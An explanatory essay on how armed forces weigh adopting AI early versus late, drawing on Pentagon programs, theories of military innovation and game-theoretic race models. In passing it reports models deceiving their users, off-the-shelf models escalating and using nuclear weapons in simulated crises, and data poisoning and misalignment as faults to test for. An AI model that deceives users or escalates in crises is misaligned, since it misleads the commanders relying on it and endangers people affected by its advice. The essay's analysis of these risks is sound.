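# Caution and the Fear of Falling Behind in the Military Adoption of AI

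## What does an armed force risk by adopting AI early, and by adopting it late?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, plan operations, recommend targets, guide weapons and draft routine paperwork. Private companies develop most of the technology, so commanders usually get the software as a finished product, often one built for other customers. They then have to decide how much evidence they need that the software works before their staff rely on it. Gathering a lot of evidence takes time, and a rival may get ahead in the meantime. If a force adopts the software with little evidence, the faults turn up in use, where they can kill people.

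A naval headquarters that plans the movement of ships, fuel and ammunition might have to decide how soon to adopt a newly released general-purpose AI model, one that answers questions and drafts documents. It could give the model to its planners next month or run a year of trials first.

An armed force that adopts AI early would give its planners software whose output is "convincing but not always correct", as Vincent put it in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). A planner could miss a wrong fuel figure in a tidy table. AI systems also tend to fail in settings unlike their training data, and data about combat is scarce, according to *AI for Military Decision Making*, a review from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A model that handled peacetime resupply well might do badly once an enemy starts sinking tankers. An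 article in Foreign Policy (2026) adds the dangers of hacking and manipulation, and cites demonstrated cases of models deceiving their users. Damage from one system may also spread. Daniel Corbin, a technical director in the US Marine Corps, told a conference in San Diego in February 2026 that he has to ask how each new system might endanger the whole network, as MeriTalk (2026) reported.

If the headquarters waited a year, its planners would keep doing slowly what software might do fast. How fast is uncertain, but one US Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes (The Decoder, *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*). A rival with similar tools could have its ships moving before the headquarters had decided where to send its own. The staff would also miss a year of the practice they need to use these models well. One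 US official quoted in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, rejects any work that the team has not run through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn.

The trials might go stale, too. Emil Michael, the US under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month, maybe every week. After a year of trials, the headquarters would know a great deal about a model that few people would still choose. (Going early does not escape this problem. If the supplier updates the model every few weeks, the planners are always using something slightly different from what anyone checked.)

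The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) faced a mild version of this choice in 2026. On 9 February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported a launch date in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, but that date slipped. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described as months of security testing. The launch came almost seven months after the announcement, although the Pentagon has cleared the tool only for unclassified work. Whether that was too long depends on what problems the testers found and how much of the wait was spent on testing.

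### Basic terms

**Adoption** means putting a technology into regular use across a force. A navy that has only bought a planning program, or tried it with one squadron, has not yet adopted it. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, complained that large organisations, including the Pentagon, keep producing impressive pilot projects that "refuse to scale". Their example of success is a program that connects the information flowing into US command centres around the world. It had a basic working version after eighteen months and went global six months later. Both had held senior Pentagon posts, and Plumb had run the AI office whose demotion their article attacks, so they are hardly neutral about that office. Their distinction between pilot projects and adoption is still useful, because a force that leads in AI research can still be slow to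 put AI into regular use.

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, the products now on the Pentagon's platform, all run on models that their makers present as frontier models. Models lose this status quickly, so a headquarters that installed last year's best model and never updated it no longer has a frontier model.

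A **decision-support system** is software that sorts information or recommends options for a person who makes the decision. It might read reports on fifty suspected missile launchers and recommend an order for striking them, leaving the choice to an officer. Such software can matter as much as a weapon, yet Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover it, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

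Soldiers and scholars commonly divide war into three levels. Picture a war over a strait that carries much of a region's oil.

- The **tactical** level is the single fight: a destroyer's crew decides whether to fire on a fast boat that is closing in.
- The **operational** level is the campaign: an admiral divides escorts and air patrols among the convoys of the coming month.
- The **strategic** level concerns the aims of the war and the survival of the state: a government decides whether an open strait is worth a wider war, perhaps with a nuclear power.

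A machine has a **human in the loop** if a person must start each action, and a **human on the loop** if a person watches and can stop actions that the machine starts. Directive 3000.09 uses this kind of distinction to classify weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). With some "fire and forget" guided missiles, a pilot chooses a ship and the missile then finds its own way there. Those count as human in the loop because a person selected the target. A gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself while a sailor stands ready to halt it has a human on the loop. A weapon that can select and attack targets with no further human intervention has its human **out of the loop**. US policy does not forbid such weapons, although a good deal of news coverage says it does. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which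 a commander can exercise in deciding how, when and where to use the weapon.

Limiting AI to decision support, where it only recommends and a person always acts, may not settle the matter. The National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* argues that as software does more of the filtering and ranking before an officer sees anything, the officer drifts from making decisions to supervising them, with less and less time to think. It adds that people under pressure are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The officer with the list of fifty launchers has the authority to reject the first entry, but may not have the time or any independent grounds to do so.

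### Too soon and too late

Tomer Atzili leads work on frontier AI in the office of the Navy Department's chief information officer. Atzili told the San Diego conference that the department had traditionally concentrated on the "risk of action" and paid less attention to the "risk of inaction". The **risk of action** is the harm that may come from fielding a system that fails or is misused, and the **risk of inaction** is the harm that may come from lacking a system that a rival has. Atzili thought the risk of inaction was especially acute with AI, and warned that adversaries would "lap us" if the department was slow.

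MeriTalk also reported that Atzili called for continuous testing of models for three faults: drift (the world no longer matches the data the model was built on), poisoning (someone plants bad data in the model) and misalignment (the model doesn't behave as its users intend). Atzili saw the same two errors in individual staff, some of whom avoid AI while others trust it too much.

*DoD's AI Balancing Act* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) traces both risks to what people believe about a technology. A force that expects too much of it becomes overconfident or creates new weaknesses in itself. A force that expects too little may hand a decisive advantage to an opponent who adapts faster. As an example of expecting too much, the article cites vendors who market language models as immediate replacements for human intelligence analysts. Its example of expecting too little is alarm over experiments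 in which off-the-shelf models escalated unpredictably in simulated international crises and often used nuclear weapons. In a study by the article's own writers, simple additions to the instructions, such as telling the model to be cautious, significantly reduced the escalation.

That is decent evidence that users can steer the behaviour. It is less reassuring than the writers suggest, because this sort of safeguard works only if somebody remembers to include it in every tool that needs it. Purpose-built military models may do much better, as the writers expect, but the experiment did not test this.

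Atzili's pair concerns what a force does and the Council's concerns what it expects, so the two overlap but don't quite match. Expecting too much of AI usually leads a force to field it too soon, but it can also lead the force to field AI too late some years afterwards. In 1983 the US military's research arm began a ten-year, $1 billion program in machine intelligence, which computer scientists criticised from the start as unrealistic. According to Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon considered the program a bad failure. Funders, including the military, then came to underestimate AI, avoiding large investments in it and abandoning promising lines of research. The dilemma had returned before chatbots arrived. CNA (2019), a research organisation that advises the Navy, was already warning it against both overtrusting AI and refusing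 to use it.

A force can adopt some AI tools too early and others too late. Robert Keisler, who directs data science and AI at a Navy engineering centre, complained at the San Diego conference that "we do AI for AI's sake", without first asking what a tool is for. An organisation with that habit can release software that nobody needs while the software it does need stays in a pilot project. This is one reason to be wary of treating speed and caution as opposites. Plumb and Horowitz call the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a false one, and the Council on Foreign Relations article recommends introducing systems in stages and assessing them at each stage. The naval headquarters could do this by letting its planners use the new model next month for travel forms and summaries, but not for fuel schedules until the trials are done.

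Adopting AI in stages reduces the harm a wrong choice can do, but somebody still has to decide when the model is good enough for the fuel schedules.

### Why the two errors look so different

When a new system kills someone by mistake, the time and place are known, and the inquiry that follows can usually find the person who approved the system. The harm from delay is harder to trace. An anonymous US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) or connect the Pentagon's platform to an inbox. This is one person's estimate of their own office work. But if it is even roughly right for many others, the Pentagon loses an enormous number of working hours, and nobody will open an inquiry into them. The effects show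 up, if at all, in a war that goes worse than it might have, where they are hard to separate from other causes.

In peacetime, officials have a reason to favor delay. They can expect to answer for approving a system that fails, but probably not for asking for another six months of trials. The harm from the delay falls on people who may be fighting years later under a different commander.

However, the risk of action is easier to see with weapons than with software that gives advice. Everyone can see that a missile has hit the wrong ship, but a bad recommendation may later look like a commander's bad judgment. The risk of action can then be nearly as hard to see as the risk of inaction, especially if nobody monitors the system once it is in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability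 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Ten projects, some of them at an early stage, are too few to give a rate for the whole Pentagon, but the three officials' uncertainty suggests that some failures could go unnoticed.

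Nobody can measure in peacetime how much harm comes from adopting AI late, so anyone can claim that the harm is very large. A warning that rivals will pull ahead may be correct, but there is no accident rate to check it against. In the AI strategy it issued in January, the Department of War (2026) ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". That ranking is a judgment, since nobody has a good measure of either risk.

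This leaves the questions of how armed forces weigh these risks in practice, when one kind of failure is so much easier to see and to blame on someone, and why AI makes it hard to separate tactical decisions from strategic ones. A torpedo's failure loses a fight, whereas a general-purpose model is closer to infrastructure because many parts of a force may come to depend on the same one. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes how the Pentagon's use of AI has already spread from managing battles to helping senior officials plan for scenarios and develop courses of action.

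In a separate study of escalation, researchers at CSET argue that leaders who use AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and an adversary's intentions take on a new uncertainty about whether the AI itself is working. If the naval headquarters learned in the middle of a crisis that someone had tampered with its model, its commanders could no longer be sure which of their ships had fuel and ammunition. The researchers warn that leaders with such doubts about their own forces might choose to escalate if war already seemed close.

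## Why are armed forces slow to take up new technology?

People who complain about slow adoption often blame "risk aversion", a phrase they use for several different problems. *Eye to eye in AI* (Nurkin and Konaev, 2022) lists the Pentagon's bureaucracy, its outdated contracting system and its "risk-averse organizational culture" in one sentence as obstacles to AI. Changing the culture would not fix the contracting system. It helps to separate unwillingness to accept failure from rules that take time to follow, and both from a lack of money, skills or data.

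Officers who are unwilling to accept failure turn down tools that are available and allowed. In 2024, while US warships were fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, one captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, blames a lack of training and of doctrine, the official guidance on how a force fights. The captain may also have been right, since a missile attack is a bad time to discover faults in new software.

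Rules can delay even a tool that everybody likes. Software on a Pentagon network needs a security approval called an authority to operate, which can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Some projects also lack usable data. The manager of an Army program that supplies AI to other Army programs told reporters in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

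One way to tell these causes apart is to imagine that every official involved had a written promise that they would not be blamed. The captain might then install the update, and the security review might get somewhat shorter if reviewers stopped asking for paperwork to protect themselves, but the Army's data would still be unlabeled.

### How one AI tool got from pilot to regular use

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is a decision-support system. It gathers data from satellites, drones and other sensors, marks possible targets, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to label drone footage.

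Its best-known trials took place at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a team of about 20 there had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The comparison probably overstates the system's benefit, because Probasco's interviewees were mainly people who had run, built or used it, and exercises against practice targets are easier than a war. Even so, results like this make other units want the software.

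Even when an armed force wants a tool like Maven, the tool has to pass several stages, and someone can stop it at each one. The last two columns of this table are inferences from what each job involves, since officials seldom publish their reasons for saying no.

| Gate | Who can stop the tool | What that person may gain from a yes | What a yes may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security authorization | The official who accepts the risk of putting it on a network | Little, as the benefit goes to users | Blame for a breach |
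| Testing | Test officials, or a commander who wants more trials | Some credit if it works | Blame for a fault the trials missed |
| Contract | The contracting officer, or a supplier that pulls out | Quicker delivery | A legal challenge from a losing bidder |
| Budget line | Service budget chiefs and Congress | Influence over a popular program | Money for older programs, and the jobs they support |
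| Training | Unit commanders | More capable staff | Soldiers' time away from other duties |
| Doctrine | The writers and generals who approve manuals | A say in how the force fights | Responsibility for guidance that may age badly |

Security checks can stop a tool even after soldiers have started using it. DefenseScoop reported that the Army had withdrawn VECTOR, a soldier-made AI tool for preparing for promotion boards, for a "compliance review". Officials said that VECTOR did not have access to the sensitive historical data it was said to use, so the review seems to have been justified.

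The Pentagon's operational test office rarely formally rejects a test plan. In fiscal 2024 it approved 24 test strategies and master plans and disapproved one. The figures don't cover how many systems passed their tests, or how long developers spent preparing the plans. The 18th Airborne worked in 90-day development cycles, each timed to fit an exercise, so that problems showed up early. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, they told its developers directly.

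Project Maven's founders were unusually skilled at contracting. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, had once supervised acquisition officers, and used a type of open call that let the team set goals instead of fixed requirements. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and the team could replace one with another. Contracts also depend on suppliers' willingness to take part, and Google left the project after its employees protested in 2018. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that Palantir won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations.

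The budget process, rather than fear of AI, delayed part of Project Maven in 2022. Congress had not passed a full budget on time, and the stopgap law that kept the government open did not fund new moves such as the transfer of parts of the project to the Pentagon's AI office. An official quoted by Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, called the stopgap "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition". Maven had to wait for long-term funding until March 2026, when the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a program of record. That status gives it a protected line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

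Training and doctrine have come last. In May 2026 the Army was still trying out a five-day course to teach instructors how to build applications in Maven. One instructor said that many soldiers lacked the skills their commanders were asking for, according to DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026). Army doctrine has traditionally taken years to write, although DVIDS's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026) describes how its writers now use AI to shorten some of the research.

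A tool can be in very wide use before it has cleared all of these steps. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that about 50,000 people were using Maven in January 2026, two months before the order on its funding. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March, so the two sources may be counting different things.

The time adoption takes also varies widely. I Corps, another Army headquarters, introduced Maven in six weeks, according to Better Peace's *Tech Adoption at Pace* (2025), a podcast from the Army War College. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands only in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), nine years after the project began.

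Probasco credits much of Maven's progress to a few leaders who understood combat, AI and contracting. One of them, General Michael Kurilla, judged the team by how efficiently it handled targets rather than by whether it hit development milestones. Probasco's explanation is plausible, but a study of one success can't show how many projects had equally good leaders and failed anyway.

### Theories of military innovation

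Long before Maven, political scientists were arguing about why armed forces change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen examined France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and argued that armed forces, like other large organisations, prefer what they already know how to do. In his account, they change mainly when civilian leaders see a growing threat and step in, often with the help of a maverick officer. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers pushed for more fighters to defend the country, while the air force's leaders preferred bombers.

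Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), doubted that civilians and mavericks could make armed forces innovate in peacetime. Officers pursue promotion, and a maverick has little influence over who gets it. In Rosen's account, respected senior officers have to create a promotion path for younger ones who practise a new way of fighting. This process is slow because the younger officers need years to reach command.

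Maven's origins seem to fit Posen's theory, but they don't cleanly separate civilian pressure from military sponsorship. Robert Work, who set up the project in 2017 and put Cukor in charge, was the civilian deputy defense secretary, but he was also a former Marine colonel who had commanded artillery. Rosen's theory gives more reason to worry about the future. Steckler reports that soldiers in the Army's AI scholar program have had worse promotion results than the Army at large, which may discourage ambitious officers from learning about AI.

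In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose complaint about pilot projects came up earlier, offers a broader account called **adoption-capacity theory**. He argues that who adopts a military innovation can be predicted from how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. A force needs both enough money and enough flexibility to make those changes.

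The theory is easiest to see in innovations that require a lot of money or a lot of reorganisation, but not both. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require relatively little reorganisation, so money has been the larger obstacle. Suicide bombing costs little, yet older groups such as the Provisional IRA and ETA did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. According to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz attributes this to how much the older groups would have had to change. Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and a lot of change, so most countries have preferred to counter them with submarines and missiles.

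A force can also own a technology and miss its main use, as the Royal Navy did with the aircraft carrier. It invented the carrier, but its leaders were committed to battleships and at first valued carriers mostly for planes that could spot targets for battleship guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that carriers could strike on their own.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI and used Maven as an example of AI that is fairly easy to adopt. Software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten any high-status military job. Horowitz contrasted it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The US military declined to fund it.

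Eight years later, the prediction about Maven looks right. The $1.3 billion contract ceiling set in 2025 is small by military standards, at about an eighth of one percent of a single year's US defense budget. The early version was meant to help analysts do a familiar job faster. Maven then spread widely, although even this "easy" adoption took the Marine Corps nine years.

But Maven has changed since Horowitz wrote. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. If 20 people really can do the work of 2,000, getting the full benefit means cutting staffs and changing careers. Horowitz's theory predicts much more resistance to that than to the software itself. A force could use Maven everywhere and keep its old headquarters largely intact, much as the Royal Navy had carriers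 but kept its faith in battleships.

Flexibility is hard to measure, which is a problem for the theory. Horowitz used the age of a terrorist group as a sign of its flexibility, and critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better one. If researchers can't measure an organisation's flexibility before it decides whether to adopt a technology, they may call it flexible just because it adopted. Horowitz warned of this kind of circularity in arguments about military culture. Maven is also a weak test of a theory about why some countries adopt and others don't, because it is one success in one rich country.

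### Barriers to autonomous drones

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026, Steckler builds on Horowitz's theory to examine what would slow the US military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as a case study. Steckler, a research scholar at the research group GovAI, drew on personal experience in Army aviation and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and academia. The paper sorts the barriers into eight overlapping groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and the time that human oversight takes. Steckler discusses which would be hardest to remove but doesn't estimate the delay or expense each one causes.

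The overlap affected Replicator, a program the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline of August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them a model that costs about $100,000 each. To avoid creating new bureaucracy, the program's leaders had used money from the existing budgets of the Army, Navy and other services. This got them around the budget gate, but the services then insisted on their existing contracting methods, and a committee of their officers chose the drones.

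Steckler's most revealing case is a program the Army was slow to end. From 2014 it paired Apache helicopters with an older drone, the Shadow, mainly to help the helicopter pilots see more, a role similar to that of the Royal Navy's spotter planes. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle, and some units left theirs behind when they deployed. The Army continued the program until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

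Army officers avoided the risk of reporting failure. They could expect trouble for saying that the Shadow didn't work, but might get a prize if they kept trying. This is hard to call risk aversion in the ordinary sense, since the Army put up with a failing program for a decade.

Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove many of the political and bureaucratic barriers, but not the shortage of factories and components. By then, Steckler thinks, it may be too late to retrain and reorganise. The paper recommends hiring technical specialists as fighters as well as headquarters staff, backing small firms, dropping failures quickly, and giving soldiers an anonymous way to report systems that don't work. It also recommends keeping testing and human oversight but modernising them. Steckler thinks the 2025 cuts of about 74 percent of the test office's staff were a mistake, because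 soldiers won't use a system they don't trust. Whether testing slows adoption overall is a separate question, but the captain who put off the update is at least one example of it doing so.

### Are armed forces really slow?

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, thinks military incentives push armed forces to adopt AI faster. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, starts from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal" technology, which will spread gradually because institutions are cautious and change is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for military AI, and Sullivan tries to explain why.

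A hospital has a reason to wait before adopting an AI tool, because a bad one may lead to lawsuits, but a commander may value even a small advantage over an enemy enough to adopt a tool early. Much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people, such as taxpayers or civilians near a target. Secrecy makes mistakes hard for outsiders to find, and insiders have reasons to describe an operation as a success. Sullivan adds that under the Pentagon's 2026 strategy, exercises that don't make real use of AI could lose resources.

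Some of the evidence is weaker than Sullivan suggests. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Sullivan treats this as a gamble no business would take, but many large businesses pay for several AI models at once, partly because nobody knows which will be best next year. The point about hidden mistakes is stronger, and the Shadow supports it even though Steckler uses the case to explain slow adoption. If people don't pass on bad news, a force can be slow to adopt technology that works and to drop technology that doesn't.

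Sullivan's account best fits software in wartime. The official quoted by Harper said the number of Maven users more than doubled, to over 100,000, after the war with Iran began. Steckler's account better fits peacetime and any technology that needs new factories, units or careers. But armed forces can sometimes adopt hardware quickly too. A small company won a contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on an Iranian design, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later.

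The two accounts also concern different people. Sullivan is mostly right that an armed force, as an institution, doesn't suffer for its failures the way a company does. But the official who signs a security authorization may suffer personally for a failure, and in peacetime that official can delay a great deal. During a war, commanders who want the tool have far more power to overrule such officials. An analyst told Steckler that Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small drones that pilots steer by video because they seemed too low-tech. The leaders accepted the drones when the alternative was losing more territory.

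## Why does fear of a rival make an armed force accept more risk?

An armed force at peace has no lost territory to learn from, as Ukraine's leaders do, so it has to guess what a rival will field and when. That guess can make it more willing to accept risk, somewhat as a war would. If officials believe a rival will soon plan whole campaigns in minutes, six more months of trials start to look dangerous, and it becomes harder to argue for them.

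The rival's officials may be reasoning in the same way. This is a **security dilemma**, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind, even if neither side wants a war. Suppose a navy gives its planners a new AI model to avoid being caught unprepared. Its rival sees only that the navy can now move its fleet faster, which would help in an attack as much as in defense, so it hurries its own software into use. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives an example from the First World War, when Germany became interested in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. These weapons increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

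In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Military AI probably makes the two kinds of force harder to tell apart. A minefield across a harbor is plainly there to keep ships out, but a program that schedules tankers and ammunition ships looks the same whether its users mean to hold a strait or to seize it. Outsiders may not see the program at all.

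### A game with two navies

A small game shows how fear alone can lead to rushing. Two rival navies each choose whether to wait for full trials of a new AI planning system or rush it into use. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

If both navies wait, nothing changes and each scores 0. A navy that leads alone gains 4, while the one that trails loses 10. A navy that rushes also loses an average of 6 from faults that the trials would have caught. (A one in ten chance of an accident that loses 60 would count as 6.) If both rush, neither leads, but each still loses the 6.

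| A navy's score | Its rival waits | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −10 |
| It rushes | 4 − 6 = −2 | −6 |

A navy that was sure its rival would wait would also wait, because 0 is better than −2. If it was sure that the rival would rush, it would rush too, because −6 is better than −10. Usually it can't be sure. Call the chance that the rival is rushing p. Waiting then scores −10p on average, and rushing scores −6p − 2(1 − p), or −2 − 4p. Rushing is better when p is greater than

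(cost of rushing − gain from leading) / (loss from trailing − gain from leading) = (6 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 1/3.

So a navy may rush even though it thinks its rival will probably wait. If it puts the chance of the rival rushing at 40 percent, it expects to lose 4 by waiting and 3.6 by rushing. The rival may notice the preparations and raise its own estimate that the navy will rush. If both then rush, each loses 6, although both preferred to lose nothing and neither was being aggressive.

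Officials should rush if the chance that the rival is rushing is above a certain threshold. That threshold depends heavily on the loss from trailing, which is the number they know least about. If they put that loss at 20 instead of 10, the threshold is one in eight.

Suppose the loss from falling behind is again 10, but the gain from leading rises from 4 to 10. A navy that rushes alone now scores 4, which is better than the 0 it would get by waiting. If its rival rushes, it still does better by rushing (−6) than by waiting (−10). Rushing is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does, so both navies rush and score −6, when both could have scored 0 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

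In the original game, a navy could solve the problem by convincing its rival that it would wait. Reassurance doesn't help once a navy gains more from leading than it loses by rushing, because it does better by rushing even if it is sure its rival will wait. Somebody then has to change the payoffs, for instance through an agreement with inspections and penalties. Jervis drew a similar lesson from the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that cooperation is more likely when each side gains little by exploiting the other, loses little by being exploited, and expects the other to cooperate.

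The game also assumes that each navy bears all the harm from its own mistakes, but Sullivan points out that much of the harm from military mistakes falls on other people, which makes matters worse. Suppose that half of the 6 falls on the rival, perhaps because faulty software starts a clash that damages both fleets. A navy that rushes alone then loses only 3 and gains 4, so even with the smaller gain from leading, it rushes whatever its rival does. Both navies still end up at −6, with 3 from their own mistakes and 3 from their rival's.

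### What the formal race models add

Real armed forces can choose how much testing to skip, and they learn about each other over time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled both in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed the model for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but thought it could apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In their model, each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

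A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it. The other teams get 1 minus their **enmity**, which measures how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing. These effects balance when

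safety × enmity / µ = 1/2, or safety = µ / (2 × enmity),

with full safety as the upper limit. At an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, both teams settle on a safety level of one half, and the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. A higher µ makes the race safer, because differences in skill are then larger and a team gains less by skimping.

The surprising result concerns information. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams when µ is 2:

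| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a leader that is a full point ahead can take every precaution. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell whether they are weak or the race is close, so they have less reason to take risks.

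More competitors can also raise the chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, it rises from zero with two ignorant teams to 60 percent with five.

It would be rash to conclude that armed forces should stop watching each other. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop that assumption. They add a number for **decisiveness**, which sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning:

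chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 99 percent of the time if it is 50.

Races are generally more dangerous when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is then riskier than each side knowing only its own. At lower decisiveness, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and states in a close race gain little by cutting corners. In the case the researchers plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. I would guess that small leads are not very decisive for most military software, which would make openness about capabilities safer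 than the earlier model implies.

In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but rival armed forces would normally both field their systems. In another extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the danger as well, and states invest less in safety. Each state's care removes only part of the danger but slows that state down as much as before. Safety can fall to half its previous level if both sides' choices affect the danger equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its own capability.

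In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study states that can wait until they know how to use a technology more safely. The danger depends on who is behind and how hostile the rivals are. If hostility is moderate, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the gap is smaller, the state that is behind cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. In that case, catching up would reduce the shared risk. A clear lead may therefore not always be safest, because the leader may relax while its rival becomes desperate.

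The three researchers also find that making a technology safer can backfire, because people respond by using riskier versions of it. If each of the two navies would lose 11 points by rushing, more than the 10 it would lose by trailing, both would wait and score 0. If engineers then cut the loss from rushing to 3, and leading gained a navy 4, both would rush and score −3. Both navies would be worse off even though each rushed system would be much safer than before.

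Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the second kind of knowledge with a model of two firms whose work may cause a disaster that ends both their profits. They suggest that the model may also apply to states. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If the firms learn this too slowly, both may keep going until the disaster happens.

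The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Suppose that news is imperfect and each firm suspects the other is the kind that never stops, but would prefer to stop at once if the other did. In this version of the model, low trust always leads to disaster. At middling trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end. Faster news can then make things worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

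In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This is because holding back does little to protect a player who expects a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway.

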